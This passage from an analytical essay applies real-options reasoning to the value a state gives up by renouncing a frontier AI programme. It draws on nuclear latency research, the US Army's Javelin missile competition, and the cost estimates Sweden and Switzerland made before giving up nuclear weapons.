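Suppose that if the first stage of the three-stage programme fails, there is a 20% chance that the work turns out to have another use, worth 40 after all further costs. A state free to pursue that use would gain 0.4 × 0.2 × 40 = 3.2 on average, which raises the starting value from 8 to 11.2. But the programme's supporters could use the same freedom to claim a discovery they had not made. If this creates more than about a 5% chance that the state pays for all three stages regardless, the strict rule is better.

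Supporters have strong reasons to make such claims. Adner and Levinthal distinguish "holding the option" from "being the option". An executive with many projects loses little by closing one, but the closure may damage the careers of the people who run it. In a state, the finance minister holds the option, while the research agency, its contractors and the region around the data centre are the option. These groups can lobby parliament as well as the minister.

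Stopping rules therefore work better for a ministry's programme than for the state as a whole. A government can give an agency a fixed sum and an outside reviewer, much as a company's headquarters can restrict a division. But Adner and Levinthal doubt that a whole firm can commit itself to a narrow response, since it may have good reason to change course when new information arrives. A government can change its own rules too, as South Korea's science ministry did with its plan for eliminating AI teams. A rule is harder to change if parliament has set it, as Sweden's did for nuclear weapons research, or if other governments are parties to it, as in a treaty. A state that doubts its own ability to stop has less to lose by signing such a treaty.

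Some states do stop, or never take the last step. In Whitlark and Mehta's counts, states with latent nuclear capacity far outnumber those that obtained weapons, which would be hard to explain if every programme ran to completion. Some governments even appear to hold the option deliberately. The political scientist Vipin Narang includes "hedging" among the strategies that states follow, and Shellenberger, in *How Nations Go Nuclear*, describes it as "develop the option for a weapon". However, the counts do not show whether states held back because of their own calculations or because an ally pressed them to.

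### Governments that disagree or change

Most of the examples so far give the state a single set of beliefs. *Belief Polarization and Investment* (Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak, 2019) models a group that votes on whether to start a project and later on whether to abandon it. The members have the same information but expect different rates of growth. The group may reject a project that every member would accept if that member could decide alone when to abandon it.

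In an illustrative case, two ministries must both agree to start a programme that costs 25, and must both agree to close it. The first result is equally likely to be good or poor. After a good result, both ministries would value the programme at 40. After a poor result, the state could close it and recover 15. The finance ministry thinks continuing would then be worth 5, and the technology ministry thinks 25.

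| Arrangement for closing the programme | Value according to the finance ministry | Value according to the technology ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The finance ministry decides alone | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both ministries must agree | −2.5 | 7.5 |

The finance ministry expects the technology ministry to block closure, so it refuses to start the programme. Both would be better off if the finance ministry could close it alone, which is also the remedy in the model. But the technology ministry would want to take that power back after a poor result.

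If negotiators asked each ministry what it would lose by renouncing the programme, the finance ministry could answer 2.5 and the technology ministry 7.5, each assuming that it would control closure. The government as a whole would lose nothing, because it would never start the programme. In the 2019 model, the problem disappears when an odd number of members vote by simple majority. The published version, *Group-Managed Real Options* (2022), finds that disagreement can delay or prevent investment in groups of any size. Models with several decision-makers are therefore a good reply to this objection, and an analyst can apply them by identifying who must agree to start and who must agree to stop.

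A change of government separates the holder of the right from its user. In the original illustrative example, the right was worth 25 because the state would build only on good news. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the next government would build whatever the news, at an average loss of 10. To today's government the right is worth

25(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 25 − 35*p*.

If *p* is above about 71%, today's government would do better to renounce even without payment, because this would bind its successor. If the next government might instead refuse to build whatever the circumstances, the right is worth 25(1 − *p*), which is never negative.

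Ministers may be unable to give a single figure for *p*. *The Timing of Green Investments under Regime Switching and Ambiguity* (Welling, Lukas and Kupfer) treats future changes in legislation as ambiguous, meaning that investors cannot attach a reliable probability to them. If the state can say only that *p* lies between 20% and 60%, its right is worth between 4 and 18. It could then accept an offer of 20 or refuse an offer of 3, but an offer of 10 would still require a political judgement.

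### An option that provokes rivals

An investor who buys a share option can lose no more than its price, but a state that openly holds an option can lose much more, although it may also gain before using it. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. The country had reactors and a small plant for reprocessing plutonium. Fuhrmann uses this case in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* to introduce the strategy of deterring enemies with the ability to build a bomb, and argues that the strategy can bring influence but also cause instability.

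Mehta and Whitlark describe a debate over whether the ability to build nuclear weapons deters attack and helps in negotiations, or invites sanctions and preventive strikes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025, although neither Iraq nor Iran had a nuclear weapon.

The danger can make a more advanced programme worth less than one that has not begun. In the earlier example, the right to finish a half-built programme was worth 57.5, and the right to build from nothing was worth 25. Suppose rivals ignore a state that has not started, but have a 15% chance of attacking the half-built programme, which would destroy it and do a further 200 of damage. The half-built programme is then worth

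0.85 × 57.5 − 0.15 × 200 = 18.9.

It is worth less than 25 if the chance of attack is above about 13%. Being closer to completion lowers the state's exercise cost but also gives rivals less warning. An ordinary option formula includes only the first effect.

Trigeorgis and Reuer answer that analysts should include rivals' reactions, as option games do. This works in principle, because the risk of attack can be counted against the value of holding the right. But Adner and Levinthal point out that the results of such models depend heavily on figures that nobody can assess accurately. In the example, assuming a 10% chance of attack instead of 15% would raise the value to 31.8 and reverse the conclusion.

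A state can sometimes lower its own risk of attack. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, gives three conditions for latent deterrence to work: the means to make nuclear material, high stakes, and the ability to reassure others that the state is not bent on arming. He considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed. In the example, if accepting inspections cut the chance of attack from 15% to 5%, the right would be worth 44.6 instead of 18.9, so the state would gain by accepting them even without compensation. The same might be true of a country whose rivals feared a sudden frontier training run.

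### Payoffs without a price and questions that stay open

Firms can usually count their gains in money, but ministers may refuse to put a price on national survival. An analyst can still calculate how highly they would have to value survival for the decision to change. Suppose another government offers 50 for a right whose commercial value is 10, and the programme has a 1% chance of saving the country from conquest. The state should refuse if it values survival at more than (50 − 10) ÷ 0.01 = 4,000. If ministers place survival above any sum, they will refuse every offer and the calculation will not help them.

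The position is different if the programme could also destroy the country. Suppose it cut the chance of conquest by one percentage point but raised the chance of an equally fatal AI catastrophe by two. A government that cared only about survival should then renounce the programme, and it can decide this without pricing anything. Status is harder to include because it depends on what other countries admire. A state may gain status by building a frontier model or by giving one up, so an analyst should probably report the effect separately from the option's value.

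Finally, some uncertainty may never be resolved, and the OECD notes that delay then gains nothing. If the news in the original example had a 20% chance of arriving before the decision, the right to decide later would be worth 5 instead of 25. A government might not learn whether a national model would decide a war until it was fighting one. A range of values describes such ignorance honestly, but it cannot justify paying to wait. A state that demands a high price for its right to decide later should be able to say what it expects to learn and by when.

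## What defence ministries have learned from real options

Armed forces often pay to learn something before they choose a weapon, and they can usually say what they expect to learn and by when. In August 1986 the US Army gave three teams of companies $30 million each to develop rival guidance systems for a new anti-tank missile, later named Javelin. It planned to take only one of the systems further. *Real Options in Military System Acquisition* (Angelis, Ford and Dillard, 2013) treats the contracts as real options to buy whichever technology proved most successful. A revised version appeared in *The Art of Managing Choices* (2014), an issue of Defense Acquisition University's research journal.

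### Three ways to guide a missile

With the first system, the gunner keeps a laser pointed at the tank until the missile hits, and stays exposed to enemy fire throughout. With the second, a camera in the missile's nose sends pictures back along an optical fibre, and the gunner steers with a joystick from a hiding place. The third uses an infrared sensor to lock on to the target before launch. The missile then guides itself, so the gunner can take cover at once. Soldiers call this "fire and forget". The infrared system was expected to perform best, but it was also the most expensive and the least certain to work.

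The study uses these figures, in millions of dollars.

| | Laser | Optical fibre | Infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 2,000 missiles | 180 | 220 | 300 |
| Chance that development succeeds | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Extra cost of repairing a failed technology | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Average cost if the Army commits in advance | 200 | 255 | 354 |
| Average cost if it cancels after a failure | 108 | 110 | 120 |
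| Value of the option, according to the study | 92 | 145 | 234 |

If the Army commits to the laser, it has a 60% chance of paying $180 million because development succeeds and a 40% chance of paying $230 million because it fails, an average of $200 million. If it can cancel after a failure, it pays an average of $108 million (0.6 × $180 million). The study takes the difference, $92 million, as the most the Army should have spent on all three contracts if it preferred the laser. The Army spent $90 million. The study also recommends dividing the $92 million according to each technology's risk of failure, which would have given about $25 million to the laser team, $30 million to the optical-fibre team and $37 million to the infrared team.

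John Dillard, one of the three researchers, supplied the probabilities, the repair costs, and the scores and weights used to compare performance. He had helped to manage Javelin's development as an Army officer, but he made these estimates for a study published more than twenty years after the Army had chosen a winner. The two versions also define the basic cost figure differently. In the first, $90,000 is the Army's estimate of the laser system's cost per tank destroyed, while in the second it is a notional cost per missile.

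### What the competition was worth

The figure of 92 treats a cancelled missile as a pure saving. It comes from comparing the cost of a missile the Army is sure to get with the cost of one it may never get, without assigning any value to actually having the missile. By this method, the option would be most valuable, at 390, if the infrared system were certain to fail.

The same inputs can be used to value the competition itself. This illustrative calculation assumes that the three results are independent and that the Army must end up with a working missile. If it commits to the laser at the start, it pays 200 on average. If it waits for all three results, it buys the laser missile when that works. When the laser fails, it buys the optical-fibre missile if that works, and otherwise repairs the laser. The average cost is

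0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 220 + 0.5 × 230) = 198.

On cost alone, the two extra contracts would have saved $2 million and cost $60 million.

The infrared missile's better performance raises the value of the competition, though not by enough. Suppose the Army would pay 154 more for it than for either of the others. The infrared system then costs 354 − 154 = 200 on average, the same as the laser, so the Army has no favourite at the start and the test results are as useful as they can be. If it buys the infrared missile whenever that works, its average cost is

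0.4 × (300 − 154) + 0.6 × 198 = 177.

The saving is $23 million, still far below $60 million.

The competition looks like poor value because the study assumes that failures are cheap to repair. If repairing any of the three technologies cost more than about $277 million, the competition would pay for itself on cost alone, because there is an 88% chance that at least one of the three works.

Repairs were indeed expensive. The Army chose the infrared system and began full-scale development in June 1989, planning to spend $298 million over 36 months. About 18 months later, the sensors were not sensitive enough, too few of them passed inspection, and the missile was too heavy. Development took 54 months and cost $443 million. The $145 million increase exceeds the study's repair cost of $90 million, and it came after the technology had passed its tests, which the study assumes show perfectly whether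 a technology will work.

Javelin became a success. By the time of the study, American forces had fired more than 1,000 of the missiles in Iraq and Afghanistan, with a reliability of almost 98%.

### Measuring the benefit of a weapon that earns nothing

The study measures benefit with performance scores, and the ranking depends on how the analyst uses them. It scores each missile out of ten on nine measures, such as weight, flight time and the gunner's exposure after launch. It groups these measures under four objectives: lethality, tactical advantage and gunner safety, which each count for 30% of the total, and ease of procurement, which counts for 10%.

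| Measure | Laser | Optical fibre | Infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Score without gunner safety, its weight shared between lethality and tactical advantage | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Full score multiplied by the chance of success | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Two parts of the Army disagreed in much the same way. Its cost and effectiveness analysis favoured the laser, but the selection board chose infrared because it wanted a fire-and-forget missile. The formal requirements did not mention the gunner's survival, although the soldiers who would use the missile cared about it a great deal. No option formula could have settled the disagreement, which was about how much a gunner's safety should count.

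The last row of the table is misleading. The study compares these scores with average costs of 200, 255 and 354, and finds that the laser is cheaper and more effective than its rivals. But the costs include repairing a technology that fails, while the scores leave out the performance of the repaired missile. If repair restores full performance, the infrared missile still performs best and the laser is still the cheapest, so the Army has to decide how much the extra performance is worth.

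A second approach values a new technology by how much it reduces the cost of meeting a fixed military requirement. *An Enhanced Evaluation Framework for Defence R&D Investments Under Uncertainty* (Ang, 2012) attributes this proposal to Rouse and Boff. Ang, who worked for Singapore's defence technology agency, thinks it suits buying equipment but undervalues research. Research also trains people who can develop technologies nobody has thought of yet, and small countries depend on such people because they cannot outspend larger rivals.

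Estimates of cost savings also leave out the harm done when a weapon is missing. Mun and Housel (2016), in *Flexible and Adaptable Ship Options*, consider a destroyer that could carry two missile launchers. Fitting both now costs about $228 million, while fitting one and leaving room for the other costs $118 million and postpones the remaining $110 million. They suggest that waiting becomes less attractive once the chance of war is above about 30%. At 30%, the Navy would avoid the second purchase 70% of the time and save $77 million on average. It should still buy both launchers now if being one short in a war would do more than $257 million of harm (77 ÷ 0.3), but that harm can't be estimated from the price of a launcher.

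A third approach uses commercial prices. Mun and Housel use Knowledge Value Added, which measures output by how long an average person would need to learn to produce it. The analyst then uses what companies earn per unit of comparable output as the armed forces' revenue per unit. For example, if a maintenance task takes 100 hours to learn and a navy performs it 1,000 times a year, the output is 100,000 units. At a commercial price of $50 a unit, the notional revenue is $5 million, so a system that costs $4 million to run earns a return of 25%, but the return falls to zero if the price is $40.

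This method may work for ship repairs, which commercial yards also sell, but it is much less convincing for deterrence, which has no commercial equivalent. Learning time is also an odd measure of military value. If engineers redesigned a task so that sailors could learn it in half the time, the method might count its output as half as valuable. Knight and Singer, whom Mun and Housel cite, object that standard real options methods assume cash flows and a market, which warships do not have.

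Commercial assumptions can also distort valuations. Mun and Housel's ship model uses a discount rate of 15% and a tax rate of 35%, although a navy pays no corporate tax. At those rates, a saving of $100 million in ten years is worth about $16 million today. Without the tax and at a discount rate of 3%, it would be worth $74 million. A government that used a company's rates to value its AI programme would put very little value on distant benefits, and would then ask too little for renouncing the programme.

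Different offices may also want different things from the same weapon. Mun and Housel choose ship features separately for several objectives, including financial return, value to the Navy's headquarters staff and value to commanders, then give priority to the features that appear on most of the lists. This is a sensible way to find where officials agree, but it would give a low rank to a feature that only one office considers vital. *Demonstrating the value of defence*, James Black's article on work by the research institute RAND Europe, also considers how the perceived value of defence differs between audiences.

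### Used in decisions, or studied afterwards

The Army kept three technologies open without pricing them as options. The researchers found no sign that it had used numerical risk adjustments to compare the technologies, either in its cost analysis or at its selection board, though it probably considered risk informally in both. Javelin is therefore good evidence that a defence ministry will pay for flexibility, but does not show that officials used option values to decide how much to pay.

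The US Department of Energy used option reasoning when it built the National Ignition Facility, a $2.4 billion laser laboratory for research and nuclear weapons work. *Using Options to Manage Dynamic Uncertainty in Acquisition Projects*, published in Defense Acquisition University's journal, describes the case, drawing on Ceylan and Ford (2002). The laboratory needed more high-quality laser glass than any existing process could make, and no supplier could promise to develop a new process in time. Managers hired two firms and funded both in phases. At each phase they could continue with both, keep one, or drop both and look elsewhere. They compared these options as the work went on but did not formally calculate what they were worth.

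Other accounts describe officials who use options without pricing them. A 2011 naval study, quoted by Mun and Housel, found that the US Navy "already executes options on its platforms and programs" without analysing the uncertainties. Koenig, another naval researcher, observed in 2009 that people who find the standard analysis incomplete often put it aside and rely on judgement.

Mun and Housel, who advocate real options, say they have taught and applied their risk-management method, which includes real options, in more than 30 US defence projects. This does not show how many decisions the method changed. Their ship study contains no real programme data, partly because the few existing applications are classified, and they recommend trying the method on an actual Navy case and tracking the results. The study's example figures also need checking. They give the total power of two ship turbines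 as 95.2 kilowatts, although their own figure of 105,000 horsepower for four implies about 39,000 kilowatts for two. Mun also has a commercial interest in the method because he founded and runs Real Options Valuation Inc., as the conference version of his paper with Housel discloses.

Ang reports that governments seldom use quantitative methods to choose defence research, despite pressure to justify their spending. The returns are often strategic and hard to measure, and exploratory projects have no past prices from which to estimate volatility. He lists several proposals to apply real options to defence, including one by Glaros in 2003. He finds the theory attractive but in practice prefers scoring methods, which can handle several kinds of benefit at once, and adds real options reasoning to account for risk.

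His preference seems reasonable for choosing between research projects. Even Mun and Housel attribute half the value of real options analysis to thinking about the options, and only a quarter to the calculation. But a government that wants compensation for a treaty eventually has to name a sum, which it can't derive from a score out of ten.

### From choosing a weapon to giving one up

Governments already give up flexibility in procurement to save money. The US Congress normally funds weapons one year at a time, but it can approve a contract for several years if this brings substantial savings. Suppose a ministry plans to buy four yearly batches of aircraft for 100 each, and there is a 20% chance that it will want no more after the first. Yearly contracts would let it stop then, which saves 0.2 × 300 = 60 on average. If the unneeded aircraft would be worthless, the ministry should give up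 the right to stop only for a discount of at least 60. The same reasoning applies to renouncing a programme, except that a ministry with a multi-year contract still receives its aircraft.

Procurement analysts ask how to obtain a capability, whereas a state considering renunciation has to decide whether to have it at all. The Javelin figures show how much this difference matters. The earlier calculation assumes that the Army must have a missile and cares only about cost. On that basis, giving up the infrared system would cost nothing, giving up the optical fibre would cost 2, and giving up the laser would cost 57, because the average cost would rise from 198 to 255. Giving up all three would appear to save 198, because the calculation leaves out the value of having a missile.

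A state that renounces its own frontier AI programme may still be able to join an allied one or buy access to foreign models. If so, it can estimate much of what it loses by comparing costs, as procurement studies do. If the treaty rules out every alternative, the state has to estimate what the capability itself is worth, and the procurement studies give it little help.

Dillard worked out his probabilities after he knew the result, and the selection board gave great weight to an objective that the formal requirements had left out. A government could learn from this and, before negotiations begin, write down its estimates, who made them and the weight it gives each objective. It could then check whether its asking price had risen because of new information or because someone had changed the weights.

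Defence ministries also treat the threat as fixed when they buy weapons. The Army wanted Javelin because its enemies had tanks, and nothing it bought would persuade them to give those tanks up. A treaty might persuade them, and a state whose rivals will renounce a programme in return may need no compensation for renouncing its own.

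## What Sweden and Switzerland calculated before giving up nuclear weapons

Neutral Sweden and Switzerland each studied nuclear weapons for more than twenty years before signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Officials in both countries estimated what a weapons programme would cost. Historians have since examined many of the files, which show what each state counted and what it left out before it gave up the right to build nuclear weapons.

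### Sweden's estimates

*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001) reconstructs the Swedish estimates from the declassified papers of FOA, the national defence research institute. Eleven days after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, an officer representing the Supreme Commander asked FOA for a report on the weapon. A first study in 1948 estimated that making atomic bombs would cost 50 million kronor a year, but it was based on little knowledge of how a bomb worked.

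The later plans relied on plutonium, which forms in a reactor's uranium fuel. A reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, which Sweden could mine itself. According to Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, Sweden chose this kind of reactor because it thought American export controls would make uranium too difficult to import.

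| Year | What the planners costed | Cost in millions of kronor | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1–3 weapons a year | 240, then 26 a year | Reactor ready by 1960 |
| 1953 | 3–5 weapons a year | 378, then 41 a year | Second reactor ready in 1963 |
| 1955 | 3 weapons a year | 250, then 30 a year | 8–10 years |
| 1955 | 5 weapons a year | 350, then 45 a year | 8–10 years |
| 1957 | Development and production, with up to 387 staff | No total reported | 10 kg of weapons-grade plutonium by 1963 |
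| 1958 | Research programme leading to a prototype | 120 | Prototype in 1966 |
| 1962 | 100 weapons | 1,115 to 1,988 | First weapon in 1972 |
| 1965 | 100 weapons | 1,950 | 5.5 years after a decision |

The 1955 study compared plutonium with enriched uranium. At three weapons a year, ten years of production would have cost 550 million kronor with plutonium, including the plant but not interest. With enriched uranium, it would have cost 875 million or 3,200 million, depending on the enrichment method. According to the study, the civilian energy programme could use most of the plant, and even the plutonium, if Sweden later decided against weapons. A decision to start the weapons programme would therefore have been easier to reverse than it looked.

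Sweden also learned a good deal by waiting, at little cost. Until the summer of 1955, FOA expected a bomb to need at least 10 kg of plutonium. It lowered the figure to 6 kg using calculations released at a conference in Geneva that year. In 1958 FOA asked to run experiments on the amount of material needed for a chain reaction, but a second Geneva conference supplied the data first. But between May 1953 and April 1954, the estimate of the uranium needed to start making three to five weapons a year had risen from 10–40 tons to 100–160 tons.

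The three cost figures in the 1962 study are for different forces, so the range between them is not a margin of error. The lowest, 1,115 million kronor, was based on a reactor built only to make plutonium, with aircraft to carry the weapons. The next, 1,812 million, was based on the planned civilian reactor at Marviken, with missiles. The highest, 1,988 million, was also based on Marviken, but with a different fuel casing, and added aircraft and submarines.

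The study estimated the cost at 5% of the defence budget if Sweden carried out the programme between 1965 and 1975, or 2.7% if it spread the work from 1964/65 to 1979/80. The longer period alone would reduce the share only to a little over 3%, so the planners presumably also expected the defence budget to grow. They concluded that Sweden could afford the weapons without significant cuts elsewhere in its forces.

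The 1965 estimate of 1,950 million kronor was lower than a 1963 estimate of 2,200 million, but officials attributed the difference mainly to the treatment of interest and repayments. The reduction in lead time from 7 to 5.5 years was more substantial, and officials thought it reflected faster progress in nuclear engineering.

### Freedom of action

In July 1958 FOA, Sweden's defence research institute, had two research programmes ready. One would develop a nuclear weapon by 1966 and would cost about 120 million kronor and need 395 staff. The other would study how to protect the country against nuclear attack and would cost 100 million kronor and need 283 staff. Parliament chose the protection programme.

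If the two programmes were alternatives, as Jonter presents them, weapons research would have cost only 20 million kronor more than the other. Series production would have brought larger costs later, but the main obstacle in 1958 was political. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had earlier favoured nuclear weapons, needed a compromise that would hold his party together.

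The compromise was a policy called freedom of action (*handlingsfrihet*), under which Sweden would keep the decision open. The government argued that the country would lose little time by waiting, because the technology was not yet ready for a decision, and could see how the international situation developed. In December 1959 a Social Democratic committee concluded that parliament did not need to decide on weapons design research before 1963.

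This was real options reasoning without the mathematics. The policy set out what Sweden expected to learn and roughly when. The 1962 study included a rule for using the option, which was that Sweden should stop its preparations and destroy the plants if other countries agreed to ban nuclear weapons, and arm if they could not agree.

The policy was weaker at keeping the option usable. A government directive for 1960/61 prohibited research intended to produce technical and economic information for making weapons, and the defence minister refused FOA's request for 5.6 million kronor to collect such information. Yet the government would need that information if it wanted to be able to choose in 1963.

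FOA obtained some of it anyway. In 1960 the majority state-owned civilian nuclear company AB Atomenergi gave FOA detailed plans for producing plutonium, including costs and staffing. Jonter concludes that FOA exceeded its instructions on a few occasions, but Olof Forssberg, a defence ministry lawyer who led a government inquiry in 1987, concluded that it never did. The prohibition disappeared after 1961/62, and Jonter suspects that the government did not want to risk asking parliament for wider powers. The Swedish budget listed part of the cost of keeping the option open under protection, so an analyst looking for that cost would have missed part of it.

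Four years of waiting also set the programme back six years, mainly because it depended on civilian reactors that were running late. In 1958 the planners expected a prototype in 1966, but by 1962 they expected the first weapon in 1972. According to the 1962 study, Sweden could recover part of the lost time if it ordered heavy water almost at once.

### Cheap American uranium

Sweden's civilian nuclear programme was supposed to make the nuclear weapons option affordable. Jonter (2002), in *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden*, quotes industry minister Krister Wickman, who wrote in 1970 that freedom of action would have had no real meaning unless Sweden could produce uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. The civilian programme included all three, and the government regarded their possible military use as "more or less" a by-product.

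American prices removed the reason to produce uranium fuel in Sweden. In 1959 an official committee estimated that Swedish uranium would cost 70% more than imports from the United States, though most of its members still wanted a Swedish mine for self-sufficiency. The United States then lowered the price of enriched uranium further, and Swedish industry turned to light-water reactors, which use it as fuel. A 1966 agreement guaranteed American uranium until 1996, enough for Sweden's first six power reactors. In return, Sweden promised to use it only for peaceful purposes and accepted inspections.

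Civilian demand then disappeared for each part of the military plan. The uranium works at Ranstad, designed to produce 120 tonnes a year, made only about 213 tonnes in total. In 1960 the managing director of AB Atomenergi told FOA that there was no civilian need for a heavy-water plant, since American heavy water for peaceful use was much cheaper. At the same meeting, the two organisations disagreed about who should pay 60 million kronor for a reprocessing plant. A fuller study in 1962 put the initial cost at 116 million kronor, plus 21 million a year to run it. By then, several European countries were planning a shared plant in Belgium that Sweden could use for civilian fuel. Marviken was to run on enriched uranium, so Sweden could not use it for weapons without breaking its commitments.

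An illustrative example shows what the loss of a civilian partner does to an option. Suppose a weapons programme needs plant costing 500, of which civilian users would pay 300. There is a 20% chance that the state will one day want the weapons, which would then be worth 600 to it. If civilian users share the cost, the right to build is worth

0.2 × (600 − 200) = 80.

If they do not, it is worth

0.2 × (600 − 500) = 20.

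In Sweden, cheap imports probably raised the defence ministry's bill more than they raised the total cost. AB Atomenergi found in 1958, 1960 and 1964 that a reactor built only for weapons-grade plutonium would be cheaper than one that also produced energy, because weapons-grade plutonium requires frequent fuel changes, which are awkward in a power station. Military planners still preferred a civilian reactor in 1961 and 1962, when they could still hope the energy programme would pay part of the cost. Without that programme, they would need plants that had no other use if Sweden changed its mind, and building them would take a separate decision that everyone could see.

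Swedish researchers wondered whether the United States had cut its prices to stop them. The US National Security Council had decided in 1960 to try to prevent Sweden from becoming able to make nuclear weapons. In January 1963 the chemist Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who denied any political motive. Jonter leaves the question open. Whatever the motive, cheap supply weakened the Swedish option more than refusal had. *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* (Jonter 1999) describes how the United States tried to keep nuclear materials and equipment from Sweden in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Sweden responded by planning the self-sufficient system that best suited a weapons programme.

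Cheap access to foreign AI models could have a similar effect on a national frontier programme if it drew away the companies that would otherwise share its cost.

### The 50 million kronor

By 1965 Sweden's military leaders saw that the civilian programme was no longer taking their needs into account. To keep their freedom of action, they would have to pay for preparations themselves. They wanted to plan design and construction and to store raw materials, so that production could begin sooner after a decision to build the weapons. They estimated that these preparations would cost 50 million kronor, about 2.6% of the 1,950 million that the weapons would cost.

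FOA, Sweden's defence research institute, asked for 6 million kronor in the 1966 budget, but the government gave it 3 million for other research, such as long-term defence planning. In Jonter's view, this decision ended the nuclear weapons plans in practice, two years before Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The refusal says something about how much the government thought the option was worth, although nobody appears to have calculated it. Suppose Sweden would have lost the option altogether without the 50 million. If *p* is the chance that the country would come to need nuclear weapons and *B* is their value in that event, in millions of kronor, the spending was worthwhile only if

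*p* × (*B* − 1,950) > 50.

If the government thought the chance was 5%, it should have paid only if it valued the weapons at more than 2,950 million kronor. At 1%, the figure would be 6,950 million. But Sweden kept its engineers and could still have built the plants more slowly, so the 50 million would have bought only a head start. The weapons would have needed to be worth even more to justify it.

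Sweden's head start is disputed. The journalist Christer Larsson claimed in the 1980s that the country had been six months from a bomb in 1965. Jonter considers this far too short, because Sweden had no reprocessing plant and too little uranium and heavy water free of foreign inspection. He thinks Sweden could probably have produced its first weapon within two years. The military's estimate was 5.5 years. Part of the disagreement is over whether to count the time needed for a single device or for a force of 100, which is much harder to make. An analyst valuing such an option should fix the size of the force before estimating how long it would take to build.

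Sweden signed the treaty in August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970. By 1972 FOA had closed its plutonium work and decontaminated the laboratories, and many of its weapons researchers had moved into disarmament work.

### Switzerland's estimates and the Mirage affair

The Swiss government supported nuclear weapons more openly than the Swedish one, but it did much less to obtain them. In July 1958 it declared that the army needed the most effective weapons, including nuclear ones. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996) shows that the government was cautious in private. That October the foreign ministry's chief lawyer told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would arm only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep their monopoly. When the chief of the general staff asked in 1960 for permission to seek offers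 from those three countries, the government refused.

In November 1963, military planners estimated the cost of making nuclear weapons in Switzerland. They expected to spend 720 million francs over 35 years using enriched uranium, or about 21 million a year, and 2,100 million over 27 years using plutonium, or about 78 million a year. The Swedes had found plutonium cheaper, possibly because they had costed two enrichment methods other than the centrifuges that interested the Swiss. The difference shows how much an exercise cost can depend on a technology that nobody in the country has tried.

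The 720 million francs included 20 million for research. On 24 April 1964 the chief of the general staff asked for the 20 million, to spend over three years on finding uranium in Switzerland, developing centrifuges and studying weapon design and testing. The same day, the government asked parliament for another 576 million francs for Mirage fighters. Parliament had been told in 1961 that 100 aircraft would cost 871 million, so the new request meant an overrun of 66%.

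A parliamentary inquiry, the first in the history of the modern Swiss state, concluded that the government had misled parliament. Parliament reduced the order to 57 aircraft, and the chief of the general staff and the commander of the air force left their posts. In June 1964 the government rejected the 20 million francs for nuclear research and allowed the general staff to employ one specialist instead.

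Stussi-Lauterburg regards the Mirage affair as the turning point, and the Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019) describes it the same way. The affair gave ministers good reason to doubt the estimate of 720 million francs, though the estimate itself did not change. An overrun of 66% would have raised it to about 1,200 million. The affair also affected the weapons directly, because the planners wanted 50 bombs for the Mirage to carry.

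The Swiss research money was 2.8% of the estimated cost of the whole programme, almost the same proportion as the 50 million kronor in Sweden. Both governments refused to spend this money on keeping the choice open, even though it was less than 3% of the cost of building the weapons. Money was tighter in Switzerland after the Mirage affair, but neither sum was large for a defence ministry.

In a new estimate in 1968, the Swiss planners put the cost of having 400 warheads after 15 years at 100 to 175 million francs a year, or 1,500 to 2,625 million in total. The yearly cost was five to eight times the 1963 estimate for uranium, but part of the increase must have come from the larger force. Nello Celio, the defence minister, had already limited the work to two or three full-time staff, although planners wanted a group that would grow from 15 to 52. In May 1968 he rejected a proposed secret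 committee. He became finance minister in July, and in 1969 officials at his new ministry refused 1.5 million francs for centrifuges.

Celio also thought Switzerland should not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty without getting something in return, but Stussi-Lauterburg reports no figure for it.

### A threshold power on 68,000 francs

Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969 but did not ratify it until March 1977. Earlier in 1969, the defence ministry had set up a committee to keep the country able to build nuclear weapons if the treaty collapsed, particularly if Germany also acquired them. Article X gave Switzerland a legal right to withdraw, and the committee was supposed to preserve the technical means to build weapons if it did.

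From 1970 to 1972 the committee's budget totalled 67,949 francs, including pay for two physicists. That is less than 23,000 francs a year, or about 0.003% of the 1963 estimate for a uranium programme, so even a small benefit would have justified the spending.

It may not have achieved even that. The committee met 27 times in almost twenty years. Its members discussed several times how Switzerland might buy and store natural uranium, but nobody mentioned that the state already had five and a half tons of it in a powder factory at Wimmis. A magazine had published the location in 1958. Over time, the committee spent more of its effort on other subjects, such as protection against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Its studies did interest outsiders. In 1985 a German military attaché who knew their titles and authors asked for copies.

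At the end of that year, the committee's chairman wrote to the defence minister asking the government to confirm that Switzerland still wanted to be a nuclear threshold country. He received little encouragement and began to consider closing the committee. Its members voted, with one abstention, to dissolve it, and it closed in 1988. The Swiss National Museum calls the Swiss bomb a paper tiger that was never more than a theoretical possibility.

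The committee could keep studies up to date, but Switzerland would still have needed to find or buy more uranium, develop centrifuges and build a plant. Exercising the option would therefore have cost almost as much as if the committee had never existed. Sweden had no committee for this purpose but preserved more in practice, because it kept its reactors, engineers and uranium deposits. For this reason, Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, considers the Swedish decision closer to a moratorium than to a permanent ban.

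### No figure for the benefit

Both states estimated the cost of their weapons in detail, and Sweden's estimates even covered the casing on the fuel rods. Neither appears to have put a monetary value on the weapons' benefits, and Jonter and Stussi-Lauterburg report no such figure. The 1962 Swedish study described the benefits as "decisive" and acknowledged "some unwanted risk", while the Swiss government spoke of independence and neutrality.

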